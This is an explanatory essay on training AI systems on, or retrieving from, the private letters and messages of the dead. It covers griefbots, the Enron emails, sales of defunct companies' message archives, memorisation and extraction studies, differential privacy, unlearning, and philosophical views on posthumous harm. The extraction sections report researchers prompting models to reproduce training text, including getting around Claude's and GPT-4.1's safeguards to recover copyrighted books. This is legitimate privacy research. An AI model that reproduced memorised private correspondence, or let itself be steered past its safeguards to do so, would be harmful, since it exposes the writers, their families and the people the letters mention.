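# Should AI systems be trained on, or retrieve, the private correspondence of the dead?

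## How do AI systems come to use the letters of the dead?

Private correspondence means messages that people write for particular recipients and not for publication: letters, emails, texts, direct messages and, by extension, conversations with a chatbot. AI developers, archives and bereaved families can now use a dead person's messages with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. Training uses a body of text to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. Retrieval keeps the documents in a store outside the model, where the system looks up passages when a user asks a question. Whoever keeps the store can delete a letter from it at any time, but removing a letter's influence from finished weights is far harder. The two uses therefore raise different questions even when the letters are the same.

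An early case used the text messages of Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur living in Moscow who was killed by a car on November 28, 2015. After his death, his friend Eugenia Kuyda reread the thousands of texts they had exchanged since 2008, as Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead*. Kuyda ran an AI startup called Luka. She set aside the messages that felt too personal and fed the rest into a neural network that Luka's developers had built, according to a passage from The Verge in ArtsJournal's *When Her Best Friend Was Killed*. The material also included texts to other friends and to family, as Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016) notes. The result was what people now call a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a particular dead person. Luka later put a version in its app for anyone to talk to, including people who had never met Mazurenko, Quartz reported.

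Several people had a stake in those texts. Mazurenko wrote them and could no longer agree or refuse. Kuyda and the other recipients had written the replies, which often help explain his messages. Seven years of messages between friends will also have mentioned many people who neither wrote nor received them. Mazurenko's family stood to inherit whatever rights he left, and his mother told The Verge that she was getting to know her son better through the bot. Luka held the working copy and decided who could use it. In other cases the holder is an archive, an email provider or a former employer.

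### Four things a system can do with the messages

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The developer starts with random weights and runs a huge mixed collection of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Afterwards, anyone with the developer's copy of the collection can read the letters in it. The text also exists in a diffuse form in the weights. Users of the finished model cannot look up the letters, but a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text. Researchers call this memorisation and measure it with extraction experiments.

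One letter is a very small part of a pretraining collection. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources for pretraining. Its one component of private email takes up 0.88 GiB. Training uses that component twice, so it makes up 0.14% of the text a model processes. At the average message length given in the paper, the component still contains about half a million messages.

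Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a much smaller collection. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, which stores the text's influence in a separate file. The file's owner can delete it, but cannot easily remove one letter's influence from it. Anyone with access to the tuned model can query it, and whoever prepared the training file was able to read the messages themselves.

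In retrieval, a search program indexes the letters. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages that match best and gives the model copies of them along with the question. The letters stay word for word in the database. Whoever runs the database can see everything in it, while users see only what the access rules allow. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company also handles the passages.

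Pasting a letter into a prompt needs no technical skill. A user copies the text into a chat and asks for a summary, or for a reply in the dead person's style. The letter then becomes part of the chat history on the provider's servers. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, read the policies of popular chatbots and found that OpenAI may use what users type to improve its models unless they opt out, while Anthropic kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days after a user deleted them, or longer where the law required it. A pasted letter can therefore end up as training text even if the user did not intend it. Courts may also be able to obtain it. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that exchanges with a chatbot should have legal protection but do not. Few rules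 directly govern how AI companies may exploit what users confide, and according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), this makes the companies' own promises unusually important.

Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EnronQA*, compared prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning on the same facts from the emails of Enron, the Houston energy company that collapsed in 2001. They wrote the facts as questions with answers, reworded them, and gave them to a small open model all at once in the prompt, through a search that fetched the 100 closest matches, or by training a LoRA adapter on them for ten passes. Then they asked the questions in the original wording. With 1,000 facts, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly with retrieval, and 79% with either the prompt or the best adapter. With 20,000 facts, which were too many for the prompt, retrieval reached 93% and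 the best adapter 75%.

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favored retrieval, because a search program easily finds a reworded copy of a question. Still, the results suggest that someone who wants facts from a dead relative's letters would gain little by training a model on them. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a family that wants the relative's turn of phrase.

### The Enron emails

The Enron emails are the best-documented case of private messages ending up in the training data of language models. On March 26, 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, posted the mailboxes of more than 150 senior Enron executives online as part of an investigation into the Western energy markets. MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013) reports that the emails included lunch plans, evidence of corruption, flirtations that revealed at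 least one extramarital affair, Social Security numbers and bank records. Most of the people mentioned had done nothing wrong. After complaints, the regulator removed the most sensitive items.

The posted files were hard for researchers to use, so Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw data from a government contractor for $10,000. Colleagues at several institutions cleaned it up for a project on digital assistants. Klimt and Yang's *Introducing the Enron Corpus* gave researchers their first overview of the data, and Carnegie Mellon University distributed a version without attachments. Copies have multiplied since. One current copy, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, is a set of files in Microsoft's mailbox format on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data. The number of emails differs a good deal between versions.

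| Version | Messages | Mailboxes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's first posting, 2003 | over 1.6 million | more than 150 | MIT Technology Review |
| Raw research corpus | 619,446 | 158 | Klimt and Yang |
| 2015 release, after removals on request | 517,401 | 150 | Ryan and colleagues |
| EnronQA selection, 2025 | 103,638 | 150 | Ryan and colleagues |
| Copy in Microsoft's mailbox format | 1,226,178 | 171 files | Hugging Face |

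People who asked for removal had their emails taken out of the 2015 Enron release, but deleting an email there does not delete it from other copies. The version in Microsoft's format has 453,832 attachments, though its makers say they modified it to reduce the risk to privacy. Another copy, Hugging Face's *Enron Email*, lets visitors browse 151 mailboxes as if they had logged in as the employee. Messages are also duplicated within the 2015 release. When Ryan and colleagues cleaned it, they found 35,339 messages that appeared in full inside other messages, mostly as quoted text in a thread. A message deleted from the sender's mailbox may well remain in the recipient's reply.

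EleutherAI put the Enron emails into the Pile so that models would learn how people write email, which the Pile's other sources did not show. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and other models that developers trained on it. Security researchers still work with these models because the training text is known. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) covers seven of them, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that the Pile holds the Enron data in multiple copies. The datasheet also reports that nobody notified the people whose text was included, that consent varied from source to source, and that those who had consented had no way to withdraw.

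One of the mailboxes belonged to Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, who was alive when the regulator posted it and died in July 2006. The corpus stayed in circulation after his death, so no one had to decide to train a model on a dead man's mail. The same will happen with every collection of messages that developers gather from the living today, as the people in it die.

### Old company files for sale

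In *Still on Dial-Up*, Ball (2025) predicted there would never be another Enron release. Ball, a Texas lawyer who had worked as a forensic examiner in the Enron litigation, cited newer privacy laws and settlements that end with the data destroyed or locked away. The prediction concerned public releases, and within a year a private market was supplying similar data.

Companies that shut down leave behind years of messages, which AI developers want because they show how people coordinate and complete tasks. When the captioning company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets, according to an April 2026 Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, a startup that helps companies wind down, brokered the sale. TechSpot reported that it had arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. SimpleClosure says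 it removes personal identifiers before licensing the material.

The largest known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data in August, bidding $10 million against $7.5 million from the AI recruiting company Mercor, as Hong (2026) reported in *'Adding insult to injury'*. The lot held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with spreadsheets, calendars and software code. The winning bid came to less than two cents a message. The deal excluded passenger profiles, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

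The seller promised to remove identifying details before the transfer, but the main dispute was over how much this would protect employees. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the US privacy group EPIC, pointed out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* that the sale agreement covered consumers' privacy but did not mention employees'. The flight attendants' union worried that the cleaned data would keep its "referential integrity". If software replaces a name with the same code everywhere, a reader can still follow one person from message to message. In October, 121 members of Congress argued that removing names does not necessarily make data anonymous, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*.

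Google agreed to leave out health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor check the result. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). If Google sells access to the data, the buyers are supposed to keep to the same terms, Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reported.

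Some of the employees in those files have probably died, since the personnel files go back to 1986, according to Notebookcheck's *Here's why Google paid $10 million for 100 million emails*. The exclusions the union won depend on the type of record, so they cover dead employees as well as living ones, but only because living colleagues had a union to bargain for them. The staff of a small company that closes through a broker usually have nobody to bargain for them. Lawmakers in Washington state are pushing a bill that would ban the sale of even de-identified workplace records. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, says current state law lets employers treat workers' messages like scrap metal, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

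The Spirit sale is well documented because a bankruptcy court handled it, and the filings list the price, volume and conditions. The public evidence about ordinary sales through a broker is mostly what the broker tells reporters.

### Platforms, families and archives

Platforms hold far more private messages than any company in liquidation. Chatbot providers publish their retention and training policies, but these rarely deal with death, after which a user can no longer opt out of training. Van Kempen and colleagues found that the companies mostly address only what happens to a dead user's account, and that privacy laws give only living users the right to demand deletion.

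AI systems can also acquire the messages of the dead when a living person signs up for a service. Fast Company Middle East describes Shortwave, an AI email service whose users must first copy their inbox to the company's servers for analysis. An inbox that goes back many years is likely to contain messages from people who have since died. Those messages enter a retrieval store with the rest, although the user probably only wanted help with this week's mail.

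Families who go to a griefbot company choose the material it uses. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026 that startups now build simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings. Individual cases such as Mazurenko's are well described, often by the people who made the bot, but it is much less clear how many families upload letters and what the companies keep afterwards. *From Personal Data to Digital Legacy* (Holt, Nicholson and Smeddinck, 2021) cites a proposal to call the people who receive a dead person's data "stewards" instead of heirs, because of the responsibility that comes with the data.

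The route through digitised archives is the least documented. A library photographs a letter, a person or program transcribes it, and the text goes online, where automated crawlers can copy it. The largest component of the Pile comes from Common Crawl, a store of web pages going back to 2008, and may well include transcribed letters. The Pile also includes Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, and Project Gutenberg has many volumes of collected letters. Neither fact shows how many letters the Pile contains. Direct agreements between libraries and developers, such as the University of Oxford's with OpenAI, are a newer route.

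For all of these routes, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given model has processed dead people's messages. Axios' *What AI knows about you* (2024) surveyed AI developers' policies and found that most did not say where their training data came from. Even disclosing the sources would not settle the question. The Pile's datasheet is unusually candid, and its legal and ethical section covers notice, consent and sensitive data, but none of the section's questions are about whether the people in the text are alive.

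### Owning, copying and disclosing

People who argue over such material often confuse three permissions. The first is ownership of the object, such as the sheet of paper, the phone or the file. The second is copyright, the right to control who may copy the wording, which normally starts with the writer and passes to the heirs. The third is the right to disclose the contents, which may depend on a promise, a duty of confidence, a privacy law or the contract under which a donor gave papers to an archive. Kuyda had Mazurenko's texts on her own phone, but the copyright in them would ordinarily have gone to his heirs. She decided for herself what she was free to show strangers, and set the most personal messages aside.

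Researchers who use the Enron emails regularly treat public access as sufficient permission. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports training on 465,611 of them and describes the text as being in the public domain because the regulator released it. But a work is in the public domain only if nobody holds its copyright, and a government agency does not end the copyright in private documents, such as these emails by Enron's staff, by publishing them. The Library of Congress, which downloaded its own copy in 2019, is more careful. In the rights notice for its *Enron email dataset* (2015), it warns that unpublished writing may still be in copyright if the author died less than 70 years ago, and that users may separately need permission from holders of privacy or publicity rights.

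Biderman and colleagues defend the Pile on different grounds. They argue that all of its contents were already public, so they were not distributing any confidential data that had previously been inaccessible. This argument has some merit, since a second copy does less damage than the first leak. But it doesn't settle whether anyone was entitled to disclose the messages in the first place, and it depends on a text being permanently either public or private. Holt, Nicholson and Smeddinck instead set out contextual integrity, which judges each transfer of information by who receives it and in what circumstances. A regulator that posts an email as evidence in a fraud inquiry is sharing it with one audience for one purpose, which does not automatically justify passing it to a commercial language model.

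In its court filing, the flight attendants' union accepted that Spirit, the bankrupt airline, could make money from its data, but it complained in a note to members that the auction filing "does not address whether the contents of the record are confidential." Copyright hardly came up, probably because a US employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write for work. Spirit could therefore own both the files and the copyright in them, and the union could still dispute its right to disclose their contents. The rights to a family's letters are usually more divided. The recipient has the paper, the writer's heirs have the copyright, and often nobody has clear authority to release the contents.

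## What can a model give back of the letters it has processed?

To find out whether a model has memorised a letter, researchers give it part of the letter and check whether it continues with what came next. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a passage extractable with k tokens of context if the model exactly reproduces it when given the k tokens that preceded it in the training data, choosing the most likely token at each step. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

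In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights hold a text in some form, from extraction, where the text appears in the model's outputs. Extracting a letter proves that the model memorised it, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model may hold passages that nobody has found a way to extract.

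The match also has to be long enough that the model is unlikely to have guessed it. Letters are full of stock phrases, and a model that writes "hope this finds you well" has not revealed anyone's letter. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model matches text by guessing. They had an open model complete Wikipedia passages from its training data, and similar passages from entries written after its training ended. For completions of 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, but also 1.84% of the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been guesses. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

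This standard suits copyright disputes, where the wording matters, better than private letters, because a diagnosis or a lover's name takes far fewer than 37 words. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) points to evidence that a model's verbatim recall does not necessarily predict what people can learn from it by asking ordinary questions. A low extraction rate is therefore only partly reassuring.

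### Repetition, size and context

Carlini and colleagues measured what increases memorisation in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a collection that includes the Enron emails. Models were much more likely to memorise passages that were repeated in the training data. Each time the training program processes the same passage, it adjusts the weights towards the same continuation. Larger models also memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones in the same family, probably because they have more room for details that occur in only one text.

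A longer prompt lets a model complete more passages because it fits fewer possible continuations. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. These figures come from a sample with far more repeated text than usual, so they do not apply to an average letter. Across the whole Pile, the researchers estimated that this model had memorised at least 1%. Estimates for language models generally range from 0.1% to 10% of training passages, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

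### An early test on the Enron emails

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tried to recover email addresses from three sizes of GPT-Neo. They used 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because most followed the pattern of first name, dot, last name, which a model could guess.

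When the researchers supplied the 200 tokens that came before an email address, the largest model produced the right address in 8.80% of cases and the smallest in 1.11%. When they supplied only the owner's name, the best result was 1.24%, and most prompts did far worse. When they also revealed the domain, the part after the @ sign, and gave five examples, the largest model reached 37%, but a simple rule for guessing addresses reached 47%.

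Huang and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised many email addresses but were bad at connecting them with their owners. They considered the practical risk low, since anyone who has the text before an address can usually read the address too. That holds for the Enron emails, which are public, but it is less certain for a letter that a biographer has quoted in part, because readers then have the start of a passage whose rest may be private.

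The researchers also warned that larger models might reveal more. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) supports this, finding that larger models repeated personal details verbatim more often. The models repeated email addresses more often than other details. They repeated phone numbers much less often, with no clear link to model size.

### Results from newer and commercial models

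*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that commercial chatbots were vulnerable too. For $200 in fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text from the model then behind ChatGPT. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. One output included a real person's email signature with contact details.

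More recent work has concentrated on books, because of the lawsuits over them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

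In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested four commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around safeguards. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

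These are worst cases, in which determined researchers tried to extract famous books. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested open models without such pressure and checked every output against the full training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of outputs were long passages copied whole from a training document. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.52%. Models given no prompt often reproduced at least as much training text as those given an opening, but most of it was licences, computer code and templates that occur many times online.

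An ordinary person's letter resembles none of these heavily copied texts. A famous writer's letter might, if many websites quote it.

### How small chances add up

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a sentence from a letter appears in an answer with probability q. One answer lacks the sentence with probability 1 − q, and n independent answers all lack it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of seeing the sentence at least once is therefore:

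1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.001, the chance of at least one such output is about 1% for n = 10 answers, 63% for n = 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1,000), and 95% for n = 3,000. An output that is very unlikely in a single conversation can therefore become likely if enough people use the same prompt.

The formula assumes that q stays the same, which is true only when the same prompt is repeated. For most prompts, q will be practically zero. The person who sees the sentence must also recognise it as real, which is hard without the letter because chatbots also invent plausible letters.

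q is the product of the probabilities of a passage's tokens, so it shrinks as the passage gets longer. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, it will produce a particular 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%, the value in the earlier example.

Far smaller probabilities can still show that a model has memorised a text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found this by comparing books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. At the strictest threshold they used, reproducing a passage would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. They suggest calling a text extractable only if someone could realistically obtain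 it. That definition is more useful for a family worried about exposure, but it leaves out most of the problem for someone who objects to the letter being in the weights at all.

### One letter or 3,000 messages

A 500-word letter is about 700 tokens. OLMo 3, an open model that Barmina and colleagues tested, trained on about six trillion tokens, so the letter would be roughly one part in nine billion of its training text. If the letter appeared only once, the model would probably never reproduce it. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim recall of text that appears fewer than four times in pretraining poses no significant privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues are a little more cautious, since they found some memorisation even of passages with only a few copies.

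Fine-tuning on one person's 3,000 messages is very different because those messages make up the whole training file, and the program may go through it ten times. An address at the top of every letter or a phone number under every email then appears thousands of times during training. Replies that quote earlier messages add more copies.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning file, trained small models on it for three passes, and then prompted them with the text that came before each detail. In one experiment, which varied how often the same 50 details appeared in the file, Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, and 90% at ten. Results varied a good deal between models; Gemma-3-1B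 reproduced almost nothing at ten repetitions and 62% at fifty.

Longer training also increases memorisation. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model first learns what its training texts have in common and then, if training continues, what is peculiar to each one. Memorisation kept rising well after the model had stopped improving on new text, and it was worse with small collections. Stopping early reduced memorisation, but least for details that are rare and hard to predict, as private information often is. A developer who wants a griefbot to sound exactly like one person may be tempted to train for longer.

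*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes small models, each trained on the emails of a single Enron employee who had sent at least one secret, such as a credit card number. The models had memorised three of those secrets.

How much it matters if a model reproduces private letters depends on who can use the model. A widow who gets back sentences from her husband's letters to her learns nothing new, but a bot open to strangers, as the Mazurenko bot was, would disclose those sentences to them.

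### Cleaning the letters before training

The simplest remedy is to remove names, addresses and account numbers from the text. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites evidence that this reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not always stop it. Software can find a phone number by its format, but it has much more trouble with a sentence about a marriage breaking down, which may identify the couple to anyone who knew them.

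Removing duplicates takes little computation and addresses a main cause of memorisation. But when Nasr and colleagues compared two pairs of otherwise similar models, those trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages slightly more often. Letters also tend to repeat the same news in different words. If someone writes to five relatives about one illness, a program that looks for identical passages will keep all five versions.

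### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. During training, the program caps how far each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two training collections, D and D′, that differ in a single record. If M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible resulting models, then:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

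A small ε (epsilon) means the finished model would look much the same with or without the record. The term δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that this fails.

Noor and colleagues used ε = 5, which is a loose guarantee in theory because e^5 is about 148, but they extracted none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts. Capping without noise was unreliable, and one model trained this way still reproduced every detail at fifty repetitions. The noise made the models worse at their other tasks. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81% with capping alone to 47% when noise was added. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) likewise found that differential privacy sometimes cut leakage more than other remedies but was unstable and often made models less useful.

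Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a less demanding method. They train two models, each on half of the collection, and penalise the first whenever it predicts a token much better than the second does. In their tests on student essays and medical cases, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance, but the method offers no formal guarantee.

A larger difficulty for letters is deciding what counts as one record. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts her friends about her divorce. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply still mentions the divorce. Even if the developer deletes the whole conversation, Bob may have discussed the divorce with Charlie in another one. A privacy guarantee for each message, or even for everything Alice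 wrote, does not cover what other people wrote about her. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public, which would exclude nearly all private letters.

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the training stage that used it. Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but the guarantee applied to each sequence of tokens, not to each person. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, they still extracted 46% of the details that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

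### Taking a letter out of the weights

After training, no particular part of the model corresponds to the letter. Training on the letter changed many weights slightly, and the training program made every later adjustment to weights that already included those changes, so a developer cannot simply subtract the letter's effect.

The reliable way to remove a letter from a model is to train the model again without it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but says it takes too much computing to be practical for modern language models. Retraining is realistic for a griefbot if the training file still exists, because the owner can delete the adapter, remove the letter from the file and train a new adapter. Neither kind of retraining changes copies of the old weights that other people have already downloaded.

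Approximate unlearning tries to remove a text's influence by further adjusting the finished model, which takes less computation than retraining it without the text. One well-known attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books left traces of them, according to *Unlearning What Matters*. Testing such methods properly requires a comparison model that was never trained on the text, and developers of large models seldom have one.

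Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that much of the work called unlearning only stops a model from outputting certain information. They would reserve the term for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. By that standard, training a chatbot to refuse questions about a dead person's letters is not unlearning.

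Nasr and colleagues found that a model can hide memorized text without having removed it. They took long passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT and gave the chatbot the text leading up to the last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a closely related model with less conversational training completed 75%. Researchers now test whether supposedly forgotten text comes back after more fine-tuning or other changes to the model, as *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) does.

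Removal is also hard to verify. If a chatbot stops quoting a letter after a family asks the company to remove it, the letter may be gone from the model or just harder to extract. Archivists who cannot be sure of their donors' wishes therefore have reason to treat training as irreversible.

### Retrieval, step by step

A retrieval system usually splits the stored letters into passages of a few hundred words before indexing them. A keyword index lists where each word occurs. Many systems also use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. As Brown and colleagues explain, texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. So a search for "money trouble" can find a letter about selling the piano, even if neither word appears in it.

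When a user asks a question, the system should check which letters that user is allowed to see. The model then answers from the matching passages, and most systems keep a log that may include the question, the passages and the answer.

The permission check works best before the search. If the software searches everything and only hides closed letters from the list of sources, the model may still use them in its answer. The rules also need to apply to individual letters, because an archive that sets access by the box will expose a closed letter filed in an open box.

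A model that retrieves a letter can quote it exactly without having memorised it, because the text is in its input. Retrieval therefore exposes the contents of letters far more readily than pretraining does.

The holder can take a letter out of the store without touching the model, but that doesn't remove every trace of it.

| Where traces remain | What happens when the holder deletes the letter |
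|---|---|
| Search index | The entry disappears only if the software updates the index |
| Backups | A copy stays until the backup expires |
| Logs and saved chats | Quotations and summaries stay until someone deletes them |
| Other letters | Replies that quote the letter stay |
| Models trained on the logs | Any influence on the weights stays |

An outdated index can still show a letter's title or a short extract after the file is deleted. Logs are a bigger problem, because another company often keeps them. Van Kempen and colleagues found that OpenAI typically removes deleted chats within 30 days, while Character.AI, which hosts chatbots modelled on characters and real people, may keep some data for legal or safety reasons with no clear time limit. If a provider trains on its logs before deleting them, a letter from a retrieval store ends up in a model's weights. Van Kempen and colleagues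 therefore ask companies to delete a dead user's data and remove its influence from their models.

Retrieval also makes it easy to draw conclusions from many letters at once. Suppose a writer mentions a trip to the city every Thursday in one letter, complains about the price of a prescription in another, and in a third thanks a neighbor for minding the children during "the treatment". Someone reading through the boxes over several weeks might never connect these passages, but a user who asks whether the writer was ill could have all three in seconds, along with a confidently worded answer. That answer can harm relatives as well as the writer's memory, and it may be wrong, for instance if two people in the letters share a first name. Access rules applied letter by letter give little protection, because an archivist deciding whether to release each of the three letters might judge it harmless.

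## Can the dead be wronged by the use of their letters?

Relatives who dislike what a chatbot tells strangers about their dead grandmother can complain on their own behalf, but it is harder to say whether anyone has wronged the grandmother. Most people believe that the living can treat the dead badly. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) gives examples such as breaking promises to them, revealing their secrets and releasing an artist's works against the artist's wishes. Philosophers disagree about what makes such acts wrong, and their answers have different consequences for letters that only a machine processes.

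Much of the debate depends on the difference between harming people and wronging them. Harming people means making their lives go worse, while wronging them means denying them something they are entitled to, such as the truth or a kept promise. A man who breaks a promise to drive a friend to the station wrongs the friend, even if a neighbor then offers a more comfortable ride.

### Kafka's instruction to Max Brod

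Franz Kafka died in June 1924 and left two notes for his friend Max Brod. In one, Kafka asked him to burn all the diaries, manuscripts and letters among his papers, unread. He also wanted Brod to ask, in Kafka's name, for the papers that other people held. Anyone who would not hand over a letter should at least promise to burn it.

Brod kept the papers and published *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926. Kafka's letters to Milena Jesenská and Felice Bauer, two women he had loved, came out in 1952 and 1967. These texts are now easy to find, so language models have very probably trained on much of what Kafka wanted destroyed.

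Brod printed the notes and defended his decision. He said that he had refused the request when Kafka told him about it years earlier, and that Kafka would have named another executor if the wish had been final. If that is true, Brod broke no promise, and Kafka's wishes were less clear than the notes suggest.

### The Epicurean problem

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, argued that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and death ends all awareness. He added that we never exist at the same time as our death. His argument was about death itself, but it applies equally to what happens afterwards. Harm seems to require someone who suffers it, a time when it happens and a difference to that person's life. When a company trains a model on a dead woman's letters, she no longer exists, and nothing the company does can change the life she had.

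Heathwood separates two principles behind this reasoning. Under the Experience Requirement, an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. Under the Existence Requirement, an event can be bad in itself for someone at a particular time only if that person exists at that time. The words "in itself" leave room for events that cause harm later. A company that dumps toxic waste can harm a child born nearby two years later, because the child will exist when the illness comes, whereas a dead letter writer will never exist again.

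If either principle is correct, Brod did not harm Kafka by reading and publishing his papers, and for the same reason a developer does not harm him by training a model on them.

Even an Epicurean has some reason to care what living people expect to happen to their letters after they die. Epicurus thought it foolish to dread something that will not hurt when it comes, but he counted pain as an evil, and even groundless dread is painful.

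### Nagel on misfortunes nobody feels

Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that some misfortunes are not states that a person is in at a particular time. He thought death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had. He compared it to a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, but we still think something terrible has happened to the adult he used to be. To see the misfortune, we have to compare his condition with his history and with what he could have become.

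Nagel also described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. Nagel thought this was a misfortune for the man even if he never found out, so a harm need not be felt. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. He concluded that some goods and evils lie in a person's relations to events elsewhere or at other times, and that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person to whom it was made.

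On this view, Kafka's friendship with Brod is central. If Brod betrayed his trust, that was a misfortune for Kafka even though he never knew, but Brod had earlier refused to burn the papers, so it is doubtful that he betrayed him. A person who supplies letters to a language model can betray the writer's trust, but the model cannot, because it never accepted that trust. A daughter who promises to keep her father's letters private and then uploads them to a griefbot company betrays him even if no human reads them. When a crawler copies a letter from a website, it is much harder to find anyone who has betrayed the writer, except perhaps the person who posted it.

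### Pitcher and Feinberg on interests

Feinberg, a philosopher of law, defined harm as the invasion of an interest, meaning a stake in how something turns out. People have an interest in their reputation, for example, which a lie told in a distant town can damage even if they never hear the lie. Feinberg asked why the victim's death should change this. In the 1970s, he suggested that a person's interests survive death and are themselves what is harmed. He later withdrew this idea because, as Heathwood recounts, it treated each interest as a little person.

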